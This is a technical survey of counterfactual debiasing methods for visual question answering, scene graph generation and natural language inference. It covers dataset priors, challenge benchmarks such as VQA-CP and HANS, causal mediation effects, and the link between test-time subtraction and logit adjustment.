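# Counterfactual debiasing in visual question answering, scene graph generation and language understanding: methods, assumptions and sources of the gains

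## Three tasks in which a model can answer without the evidence

Counterfactual debiasing is a family of techniques for correcting machine-learning models that give the usual answer instead of one based on the particular example. The models answer questions about images, label the relations between objects in a photograph, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In each task, the answer should depend on a part of the input called the evidence, such as the image or the first of the two sentences. The models learn from large collections of examples labelled by people, in which certain answers are far more common than others for a given question, pair of objects or turn of phrase. A model learns those frequencies as a prior, an expectation about the answer that does not depend on the evidence, and this prior is often enough to score well.

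Since about 2019, researchers have tried to remove such priors with methods from causal inference, the branch of statistics for distinguishing causes from correlations. The most common method is test-time subtraction, which its inventors call counterfactual inference. Researchers run the model as usual, compute what it would output with the evidence withheld, and subtract those scores from the ordinary ones.

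### One example of each task

In visual question answering, a system answers an ordinary-language question about an image, usually by choosing from a fixed list of a thousand or more candidates. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a photograph of green bananas with the question "What color are the bananas?" Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so a model that relies on its language prior (what it has learned to expect from the wording alone) wrongly answers "yellow". The same prior is partly useful, though, because the words "what color" rule out every answer that is not a colour.

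Scene graph generation turns a photograph into a graph. The system draws a box around each object, names the object, and labels the relation between pairs of objects, which yields triplets such as "woman, riding, motorcycle". *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog standing on a surfboard. A trained model labels the relation "on", because "on" is far more frequent in the training data than "standing on". Unlike "yellow", this answer is true but uninformative. Annotators also tend to write "on" where they could have been more exact, so the annotations often count it as correct.

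The third task is natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the premise "The nurse near the singer walked" and the hypothesis "The singer walked", the right label is neutral, because "walked" describes the nurse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference* (Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair to illustrate a shortcut. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and models have learned that such pairs are nearly always entailments. Two related tasks also use paired texts. Fact verification checks a claim against a passage, and paraphrase identification decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

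### What a prior alone can score

In VQA v1, the first version of the standard dataset for questions about images, "tennis" is the correct answer to about 40% of questions about sport, and "yes" is the correct answer to nearly 90% of questions that begin "Do you see a ...". Niu and colleagues attribute the frequent yeses to the question writers, who could see the image and tended to ask about things in it.

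*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) tested, on the whole dataset, bias-only models, which receive only the part of the input that should not be enough to answer. A rule that always gave the most common training answer for the question type scored 35.1%. A neural network given the question but no image scored 48.2%, about four fifths of the 61.0% scored by the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, which did use the image.

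To weaken the prior, the second version, VQA v2, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. This spread the answers more evenly, raising their entropy within a question type by 56% on average, according to *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), but the network without images still scored 43.0%.

For scene graphs, the strongest prior is how often each relation occurs between two kinds of object. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) measured this prior in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with annotated objects and relations. The most frequent relation for a given pair of object names was correct 70% of the time, and the five most frequent included the correct one 97% of the time. The paper also built a baseline in which a trained detector finds and names the objects, and each overlapping pair is then assigned its most common relation.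 The baseline reached 30.1% on recall@100, the share of annotated relations that appear among a system's 100 highest-ranked predictions for an image, while the paper's full neural network reached 30.3%. The baseline uses the image to find and name the objects but, apart from checking for overlap, ignores how they stand to each other. When both systems were given the correct boxes and names, the baseline reached 62.2% and the full network 67.1%, so the pixels did contribute something.

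Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reported the equivalent result for language inference in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses of SNLI, a large inference dataset, without the premises. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI (also written MNLI), which covers more genres of text, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

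Hypotheses can reveal their labels because the crowd workers who wrote them, one per label for each premise, fell into habits. For a contradiction they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never", for a neutral hypothesis they added a purpose, and for an entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the example hypotheses were that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). Length also helps predict the label, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

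In FEVER, a fact verification dataset, annotators made false claims by altering true ones, which left similar traces in the wording. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the training occurrences of "did not" were in claims labelled "refutes". They trained BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on the claims alone, and it reached 61.7% accuracy against a majority baseline of 33.3%. To test whether knowledge of the world could explain this, they trained another claim-only network twice, once with word representations that carry some of that knowledge and once with random ones. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the random ones, at 54.1% compared with 57.3%, which makes the phrasing the more likely source.

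Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 0.72 on SNLI examples and 0.88 on examples written by GPT-4. Citing recent studies, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs* that current large language models may also still use dataset biases when they answer.

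### Tests in which the prior fails

A model that answers without the evidence can still score well on an ordinary test set, because that set has the same statistics as the training data. Researchers therefore built out-of-distribution tests, in which a known correlation no longer holds.

The standard out-of-distribution benchmark for visual question answering is VQA-CP, short for "changing priors". Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation questions of VQA and grouped them by question type and correct answer. The type is one of 65 prefixes, such as "What color is the". "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" is grouped with "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but the same question about a black dog goes into another group. They put each whole group in either training or test, so no combination of prefix and correct answer occurs in both. The assignment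 was greedy, although *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes it as random. The procedure alternated between adding a group to test and adding to training the group that covered the most test words still missing from training. As a result, the training questions of VQA-CP v2 contain 99% of the words in the test questions. The test set holds about a third of the data. In the version made from VQA v1, "tennis" is the most common answer to "what sport" questions in training and "skiing" in test.

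The rule that returns the most common training answer drops from 35.1% on VQA v1 to 8.4% on VQA-CP v1, where it would score zero if annotators always agreed on the correct answer. The question-only network drops from 48.2% to 20.2%, and the 2016 challenge winner from 61.0% to 34.4%. Training and test images come from the same source, so unfamiliar images cannot explain these drops. Answers that are common in training are rare in test and vice versa, which complicates the benchmark's later use because a method can exploit this reversal without making better use of the image.

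In language the usual instrument is a challenge set, a test set built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, made HANS for inference models. It targets three shortcuts, each a narrower case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: assume that a premise entails anything made up of its own words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
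- Subsequence: assume that it entails any unbroken run of its words. The nurse and the singer belong here.
- Constituent: assume that it entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

For each of three shortcuts, HANS has five sentence templates where the shortcut works and five where it fails, with 1,000 examples generated from each template, or 30,000 in all. It uses two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences.

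McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. All four did well on its ordinary test set but almost always chose "entailment" on HANS. On examples where a shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would give 50%, so the models were systematically misled. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped. The training data did little to discourage the overlap shortcut, since 2,158 MultiNLI examples support it and 261 contradict it.

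Gururangan and colleagues built SNLI-hard from the SNLI test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The examples it got right form the easy part. The best of the three inference models they tried scored 86.5% on the full test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The hard part still contains clues. For example, if the classifier gets every contradiction containing "no" right, the hypotheses with "no" left in the hard part are neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels.

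FEVER-Symmetric avoids that flaw by pairing every claim with one passage that supports it and one that refutes it, so no word in the claim can predict the label. Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second pair for each, with the same label but the opposite facts. For example, they started with "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a supporting passage, and added "Tim Roth is an American actor" and a passage supporting that. Swapping the passages gives two more pairs, both labelled "refutes". The set has 956 pairs. BERT's accuracy was 58.3% on the newly written pairs, compared with 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims.

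For paraphrases, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, collected 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words. They made the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters checked them. A typical pair with different meanings is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Researchers often use a subset of 677 question pairs to test models trained on QQP, a set of over 400,000 question pairs. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), BERT scored 91.3% on QQP and 32.2% on PAWS. Zhang and colleagues found that adding PAWS examples to the training data raised strong models' accuracy on PAWS from below 40% to 85%, which suggests that those models could use word order but that their earlier training data had not required it.

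### Recall, mean recall and zero-shot recall

Researchers working on scene graphs mostly left the data unchanged and changed the evaluation measure. Visual Genome has about 108,000 images and about 37,000 relation labels, 92% of which occur no more than ten times. The standard version therefore keeps only the 150 most frequent object types and the 50 most frequent relation types, with 70% of the images for training and the rest for testing. *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing* (2017) defined three sub-tasks on this version. In predicate classification, the system receives the objects' boxes and names and predicts only the relations. In scene graph classification, it receives only the boxes and predicts the names and relations. In scene graph detection, it receives only the image and predicts the boxes, names and relations. The 30.1% and 30.3% above are for scene graph detection.

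The measure is recall rather than precision because annotators labelled only some of the relations in each image, and under precision, correct but unlabelled relations would count as errors. Recall@K is the share of an image's annotated relations that appear among the system's K highest-scoring predictions. The system may predict only one label for each pair of objects, so it cannot predict both "on" and "standing on" for the same pair.

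Suppose a test set has 100 annotated relations, 90 "on" and 10 "standing on", and that all predictions fit within the top K. Four of the "standing on" cases are dogs on surfboards, a triplet that never occurs in training. Model A labels everything "on". Model B distinguishes the two relations but makes some mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "on" found | 90 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| "standing on" found | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
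| Unseen triplets found | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Mean recall | 50% | 70% |
| Zero-shot recall | 0% | 50% |

Mean recall computes recall separately for each relation type and averages the results, so ten cases of "standing on" and ninety of "on" count equally. Zero-shot recall counts only triplets absent from the training data, so knowing which relation usually holds between a dog and a surfboard doesn't help. Model B has lower plain recall partly because the annotators recorded "on" for some dogs that are standing.

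The choice of measure matters as much on real data. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, a frequency baseline has a mean recall@100 of 7.1% in scene graph detection and the neural network of Zellers and colleagues has 6.6%, while both kinds of system reach roughly 30% on plain recall. But mean recall tends to rise whenever predictions shift from common labels to rare ones, even if the system makes no better use of the image.

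### Causes, mediators and effects

The methods state their aims in terms of causal inference. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects directly, and it has no cycles. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug and Y how far the patient recovers, on a scale of 100. If doctors prescribe the drug mainly to severely ill patients, severity affects both X and Y. Severity is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other, and it can make a good drug look harmful. An intervention, written do(X = x), removes this problem by setting X from outside, as a randomised trial does. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into X. If X and Y have no confounder, setting X to a value gives the same distribution of Y as observing that value. *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual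 Reasoning* applies the same idea to text and assumes that an unobserved confounder affects both the sentences and their labels.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts. If the drug fights the infection and also improves sleep, which speeds recovery, then sleep, M, is a mediator between X and Y. Let x mean taking the drug and x₀ not taking it. M(x) is then the patient's sleep with the drug, and Y(x, M(x₀)) is the recovery of a patient who takes the drug but sleeps as if without it. In this invented example, recovery is 20 with neither the drug nor the better sleep, 40 with the drug alone, 30 with the better sleep alone and 70 with both.

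| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)) | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(x, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)) | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x₀)) | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Total direct effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x₀, M(x)) | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(x₀, M(x)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)) | 30 − 20 = 10 |

The direct effects bypass the mediator and the indirect ones pass through it. The total effect splits in two ways:

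total effect = natural direct effect + total indirect effect (50 = 20 + 30)

total effect = total direct effect + natural indirect effect (50 = 40 + 10)

Some authors write "pure" where others write "natural". Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues credit the decomposition to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who published it in 1992. The two splits differ because the drug adds 20 points for a patient who sleeps badly and 40 for one who sleeps well. One split counts the extra 20 points in the indirect effect, and the other counts them in the direct effect. If the drug added the same number of points in both cases, the two splits would be the same.

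Niu and colleagues rank answers by a total indirect effect and Tang and colleagues rank relations by a total direct effect, so the distinction between direct and indirect effects applies to the models too. A patient cannot both take a drug and sleep as though they had not taken it, so medicine has to estimate such effects under assumptions. Researchers can compute them directly in a neural network by running it with one input changed and the rest held fixed. The network still needs a value in place of a missing input, and researchers have to choose it. Niu and colleagues use a learned constant that gives every answer the same score, and Tang and colleagues use the average object feature over the training set.

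## What each method assumes about causes and confounders

Researchers draw a causal graph to decide which paths run through a model before they switch one off. The debiasing methods use graphs that differ in what the cause is, whether anything confounds it, and which arrow carries the bias.

### The graphs

For visual question answering, Niu and colleagues draw a causal graph with four nodes: the question Q, the image V, the answer A, and K, the "multi-modal knowledge" that a network forms by combining question and image. Arrows run from Q and V to K, and from Q, V and K to A. They treat the direct arrow from Q to A as the bias, and want to keep what the question contributes through the mediator K. They assume that the question has no confounder, so they drop the do-operator.

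Tang and colleagues take X, the visual features of a pair of objects, as the treatment. X affects the relation scores Y both directly and through Z, the names that the network gives the objects. The image I is a common cause of X and Y, because it also affects Y through the objects' surroundings. Tang and colleagues subtract the scores computed with average features from the scores computed with the real features, and they use the same image for both, so the image cannot differ between the two terms. They also keep the names that the real features produced. Letting the names change too would give the total effect, which in their view removes only a general bias of the whole dataset, like the intercept in a linear equation, and leaves the bias tied to particular objects, such as a dog and a surfboard.

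In the causal graph that Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues use for language inference, the treatment is an annotation artifact A, such as a worker's habit of reusing the premise's words. A affects the text X, X affects the prediction Y, and A also affects Y directly. They say that A creates a spurious correlation as a common cause of X and Y, yet they treat X as a mediator. Both descriptions fit the graph, because X is a mediator of A's effect on Y, and A is a confounder of X's effect on Y. Estimating X's effect calls for backdoor adjustment, which averages predictions over the values of A, weighted by how common each value is overall. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues do only the mediation analysis, which subtracts A's direct effect.

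CICR, the method in *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, uses causal intervention during training to adjust for an unobserved confounder of sentences and labels, such as a preference among annotators. At test time, it uses counterfactual reasoning to remove the direct effect, which it treats as the bias, and keep the indirect effect.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding*, use no mediator and no subtraction. In their graph the sentences X affect the label Y, and a confounder C, which may consist of several unknown factors, affects both. Their examples of C are the word overlap between premise and hypothesis and the experience of the crowd worker, since novices tend to write simpler sentences. Ordinary training and intervention then differ only in a weight:

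P(Y | X) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) P(c | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) P(c)

Yu and colleagues approximate the intervention by splitting the training data into groups on which a model behaves differently, then training for predictions that suit every group. Their formula sums over all values of the confounder c, so P(Y | X, c) must be defined for each value. Worker experience meets this requirement because either a novice or a veteran could have written a given pair of sentences, but word overlap does not, because each pair has exactly one degree of overlap and P(Y | X, c) has no meaning for any other.

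*Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents CORSAIR, a method for debiasing models that classify whole documents, for example by sentiment. It targets label bias, where one category dominates the training data, and keyword bias, where a model associates an innocent word such as "black" with a negative label. In the paper's causal graph, the confounder is the trained model M, which has absorbed both biases and affects the document's representation X and the prediction Y. But a confounder has to vary to make two other variables correlate, and a single trained model is the same for every test document. In practice, CORSAIR simply masks every word to measure the label bias and only the main content to measure the keyword bias. Qian and colleagues call the masking an intervention, but it produces a baseline to subtract and does not adjust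 for a confounder.

| Work | Treatment | Mediator | Confounder | Counted as bias | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Question and image | Joint knowledge | None | Question's direct path to the answer | Effect through joint knowledge, and the image's direct path |
| Tang and colleagues | Visual features of two objects | Names of the objects | Image, the same in both runs | Effect of names and surroundings | Direct effect of the features |
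| Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues | Annotation artifact | Text | No adjustment | Artifact's direct path to the prediction | Effect through the text |
| *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning* | Sentences | One, at test time | One, unobserved | Confounding and the direct effect | Indirect effect |
| Yu and colleagues | Sentences | None | Several, unknown | Path through the confounders | Effect of the sentences on the label |
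| Qian and colleagues | Document | None | Trained model | Output for masked documents | The remainder |

### One subtraction under several names

The subtraction methods' formulas for ranking labels look much more alike than their graphs do. In the table below, a star, bar, hat or tilde marks an input replaced with a constant, an average or a mask. Y, Z, f, F_m and F_b are scores from a network or classifier, and c, λ̂ and λ̃ are tuned weights.

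| Work | Score for a label | Name of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v*, k*) | Total indirect effect |
| Tang and colleagues | Y(x, z, u) − Y(x̄, z, u), where u is the image | Total direct effect |
| Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, version 1 | Y(a, x) − Y(a, x*) | Total indirect effect |
| Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, version 2 | F_m(x) − c · F_b(a) | Total effect of the model |
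| Qian and colleagues | f(x) − λ̂ f(x̂) − λ̃ f(x̃) | Direct effect |

Each row is the score with everything available minus the score with only the biased input, except that Qian and colleagues subtract two such scores, one of them from a document with no words left. The effects have different names because researchers use "treatment" for different things. Niu and colleagues include the biased input in the treatment along with the image, so the bias is a direct effect and they keep the indirect one. Tang and colleagues treat only the evidence, so much of the bias passes through the mediator and they keep the direct effect. A direct effect is therefore not necessarily a bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025), which applies the same subtraction to medical screening, makes this assumption explicit by saying that the total indirect effect is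 unbiased "if we treat the direct effect" as bias.

What the subtraction removes also depends on how the network combines its inputs. In one of the two versions that Tang and colleagues test, the relation score is a sum of three terms, one each for the features, the surroundings and the names. Writing these as F, S and N, and the feature term for the average input as F̄, the subtraction gives

(F + S + N) − (F̄ + S + N) = F − F̄

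In the version of Tang and colleagues' scene graph model that adds separate terms for features, surroundings and object names, the last two terms cancel exactly. The "counterfactual" score is then the feature term alone, measured relative to an average pair of objects, and a researcher could get it by ignoring the other two terms. Their other version multiplies the feature term by a gate that depends on all three inputs, so nothing cancels and the context still influences the result.

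In such non-linear models the inputs interact, as the drug and the better sleep did, and the effects of separate paths need not add up to the total. Pearl warns in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that subtracting one effect from the total therefore may not give the other. Niu and colleagues choose the total indirect effect over the natural indirect effect because the question is then present in both terms, so the score keeps the interaction and the useful context that comes with it. That choice is sensible, but it depends on what they want the model to do, and the causal graph would allow the natural indirect effect equally well.

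### Graphs of a network and graphs of the data

Tang and colleagues describe the arrows in their graph as data flows with learned parameters, so the graph represents a trained network. The network's builders know every arrow and can set any node to any value, and no hidden variable can interfere, so they can measure exactly how much a score depends on a given path. To learn whether that path leads to wrong answers, they need a different graph, one that shows how the images, questions and labels came about. Drawing it requires evidence about how people collected the data.

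In visual question answering, the causal graph of the network differs from that of the data. The network of Niu and colleagues takes the question and the image as separate inputs, and neither affects the other. But the people who wrote the questions could see the images, so in the data the image affects both the question and the answer, which makes it a confounder. The assumption of no confounder therefore holds for the network but not for the dataset. This does not invalidate the subtraction, which uses only the network, but it means the direct effect is a property of the model, not the effect of the question on the true answer.

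Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues mix the two kinds of graph. Their artifact A is a worker's writing strategy, which is part of how the data was produced, while their Y is a network's prediction. They justify the arrow from A to Y on the grounds that a bias-only model predicts far better than chance, and infer that changes in A affect Y. But accuracy above chance shows only a correlation, which would also arise if the label came first and shaped the wording.

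In MultiNLI the label came first, because workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to match it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats this dataset as anti-causal, meaning that the label causes the text. Yu and colleagues and Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues instead draw the causal arrow from the text towards Y.

Veitch and colleagues show that the direction matters for training. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if its output would stay the same had Z been different and everything else equal. Nobody can observe such alternative texts in an ordinary dataset, but invariance implies a statistical pattern that researchers can check:

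- If the text causes the label and the two have a confounder, the predictions must be independent of Z.
- If the label causes the text, the predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.

Suppose Z is the presence of a negation word. Contradictions in MultiNLI contain more negations than other pairs do, so even a perfect model predicts "contradiction" more often when a negation is present. A penalty that enforces overall independence between the predictions and Z therefore penalizes a perfect model, while one that enforces independence within each label does not.

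Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with each penalty and measured accuracy on the worst of the groups formed by label and negation. The within-label penalty raised this accuracy sharply and lowered overall accuracy slightly, while the overall penalty did no better than ordinary training. In another test, the model had to predict whether an Amazon review was about clothing, regardless of the review's sentiment. The mismatched penalty made its predictions more sensitive to swapped sentiment adjectives than they were with no penalty. These are training penalties, so the results apply to test-time subtraction only by analogy, but they show that assuming the wrong causal direction can make a debiasing method worsen the bias it targets. Veitch and colleagues add that satisfying the independence pattern does not guarantee invariance, and that they do not know how to extend the approach to tasks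 such as question answering.

### What it takes to estimate a natural effect

Researchers who have only a causal graph of the data must ask whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that observations determine it. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. To measure the natural direct effect, an experimenter would have to hold each patient's aspirin at the level that patient takes without the drug, which means observing the same patients with and without treatment. The controlled direct effect is simpler because it fixes the aspirin at one dose for everybody, and an experimenter can estimate it by randomising both drug and dose. The two effects can differ. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug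 helps that patient only in combination with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero but the controlled direct effect at a full dose of aspirin is not.

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the four conditions under which Pearl identifies natural effects. For the drug that also improves sleep, they are that, after adjustment for what the researchers have measured:

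- Nothing affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.
- Nothing affects both sleep and recovery.
- Nothing affects both who takes the drug and how they sleep.
- How a patient would recover with a given treatment and a given amount of sleep is independent of how that patient would have slept under the other treatment.

Randomising the drug removes confounding that involves who takes it, but not confounding between sleep and recovery. An anxious patient, for example, may sleep badly and recover slowly in either group. No experiment can check the last condition, because it concerns two treatments that the same patient cannot have at once. Pearl recounts that researchers avoided natural effects for nine years after Robins and Greenland pointed out this difficulty in 1992.

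These difficulties do not arise with a neural network. In the method of Niu and colleagues, the natural direct effect is also a controlled direct effect, because the method represents absent knowledge with the same value for every example and fixes the mediator at that value. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) classes the controlled effect as an ordinary do-expression and the natural one as a counterfactual that requires more intricate conditions.

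Some statisticians doubt that mediation analysis needs counterfactuals. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) splits the treatment into components that each act along their own path, and defines the effects by intervening on one component and not the other. For a drug, someone has to argue that such components exist. In the network of Niu and colleagues they exist by design, because the question enters separately through a question-only branch and a branch that combines it with the image. Feeding the question to only one branch is an ordinary intervention on two inputs. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) also derives natural direct effects without counterfactuals, and questions whether counterfactuals deserve the separate rank Pearl gives them. Test-time subtraction can be described as switching off part of a network without changing the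 calculation, and calling it counterfactual adds no evidence that the part was harmful.

### Features that are misleading but necessary

Subtracting a biased input's contribution makes most sense if that input should have no influence of its own. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that this condition fails for many of the best-known shortcuts. In a film review, replacing the director's name "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change the sentiment. In language inference, however, removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" can change the label from contradiction to something else, so even a perfect reader has to take the word into account.

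Two probabilities from the causal literature distinguish features such as a director's name from features such as negation and word overlap. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature took another value. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. The director's name scores low on both, while negation and word overlap have high necessity and low sufficiency. For example, word overlap has high necessity when the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", because changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and makes the label neutral.

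This adds an arrow from text to label, alongside the one that Veitch and colleagues draw from label to text. The two are compatible because Joshi and colleagues ask how the correct label would change if someone edited the text, while Veitch and colleagues ask how the examples came to exist. Joshi and colleagues accept that crowd workers' habits also contribute to the correlation between negation and contradiction.

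Their experiments on MultiNLI compare word overlap with an irrelevant feature they added, a "!!" at the end of the hypothesis that mostly appeared with the label "neutral". They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a large pretrained model, on data in which neither feature predicted the label, then repeatedly removed from its internal representation whatever allowed a simple classifier to detect the feature being tested. Removing the punctuation information barely reduced accuracy. Removing most of the overlap information took about 300 rounds and sharply reduced accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. Balancing the labels also did not make accuracy independent of overlap. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, although overlap did not predict the label in training. This is probably because the two groups require different skills, such as knowing synonyms in one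 and facts about the world in the other.

A feature of this kind also complicates the tests, because the makers of a challenge set have to bring in other constructions to change the label while keeping the overlap complete. RoBERTa correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MultiNLI's development data. HANS uses passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score there combines the effects of reliance on overlap and unfamiliar grammar.

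Complete invariance can be the wrong aim even when it is achievable. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor does not always have the best worst-case performance when the spurious correlation shifts, because it must ignore everything the feature influences, including what is informative in every dataset. For example, if enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, and readers find those more helpful, a predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment cannot use all the information in a review's length and detail.

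Test-time subtraction requires less than invariance. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues keep the artifact's effect through the text, so a negation can still affect the prediction when the main model reads it in its sentence. But the path these methods remove can carry both useful and harmful influence. In the graph of Niu and colleagues, the arrow from question to answer carries both the expectation that bananas are yellow and the knowledge that the answer is a colour. In the graph of Tang and colleagues, the arrow from object names to relation carries both the overrepresentation of "on" and the knowledge that people read books rather than eat them. Both groups want to remove only the harmful part, but neither graph has a separate arrow for it. Whether the useful part survives depends on what the other branches learned in training and how the network combines them.

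## Dividing out a prior, and training against a bias-only model

Whether it helps to remove everything that flows from the question to the answer depends on how answers relate to questions in the test data. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let b be the biased input and e the evidence, such as the question and the image in visual question answering. For each label y,

p(y | e, b) ∝ p(e | y, b) · p(y | b)

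where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". The term p(y | b) is the prior. The term p(e | y, b) is how often evidence like this occurs among examples with this question and this answer.

Now suppose the test data have a different prior, q(y | b), but the same p(e | y, b). The correct probabilities for the test data are then

q(y | e, b) ∝ p(y | e, b) · q(y | b) / p(y | b)

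The best correction to a trained model therefore depends on the test prior:

- If the prior is the same as in training, q and p cancel, and the model's own output is already the best prediction.
- If all labels are equally likely given b, the best rule divides by p(y | b), or subtracts log p(y | b) from the logit.
- If the test prior is the inverse of the training prior, so that q(y | b) ∝ 1 / p(y | b), the best rule divides by p(y | b) squared.

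If the answer to a question is "yes" 80% of the time in training, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for a particular image, then the image is mild evidence for "no" because it lowered the probability from 0.8. Dividing by the prior gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 for "yes" and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for "no", which rescale to 0.37 and 0.63. Dividing by the square of the prior gives 1.09 and 7.5, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87. The values 0.7, 0.37 and 0.13 are each correct for one of the three kinds of test data. A model that divides will answer "no" here, which is wrong 70% of the time if the training prior still holds.

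The effect on overall accuracy is easiest to see when each image gives the model one clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and when the training prior is again 80% "yes".

| Rule | Test data 80% "yes" | Test data 50% "yes" | Test data 20% "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prior | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Divide once | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Divide by the square | 20% | 50% | 80% |

A model that keeps the prior always answers "yes", because a 70% clue cannot outweigh an 80% prior. A model that divides by the square of the prior always answers "no", which scores 80% on the reversed test data without using the image either. Only the model that divides by the prior once gives answers that depend on the image.

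All of this requires p(e | y, b) to be the same in training and test, which is doubtful on these benchmarks. The unfamiliar grammar of HANS changes the evidence itself, and dividing by a prior cannot correct for that. VQA-CP never puts the same pair of question type and correct answer in both training and test. If annotators always agreed, the training prior of every correct test answer would therefore be zero, and the rule would divide zero by zero. A real model gives such answers small positive scores, so the result depends on how well it transfers what it learned about "skiing" or "green" from other types of question.

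### Logit adjustment

Researchers who work on classification with a few common labels and many rare ones use the same rule with a prior that does not depend on b. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, aim to minimise the balanced error, which is the error rate for each label averaged equally over labels. Mean recall in scene graph generation averages over relation types in the same way. The best classifier for the balanced error picks the label with the highest p(y | x) / p(y), where x is the whole input. In practice it picks the label with the highest

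f_y(x) − τ · log π_y

where f_y is the logit, π_y is the label's frequency in the training data, and τ sets the strength of the correction. Menon and colleagues trace the version with τ = 1 to work from the 1990s. It is exact if the network's probabilities are right. Because they often are not, Menon and colleagues treat τ as a parameter to tune. But τ = 2 is also the best rule for test data with an inverted prior. A large tuned value could therefore reflect either badly scaled probabilities or a test set in which common labels have become rare.

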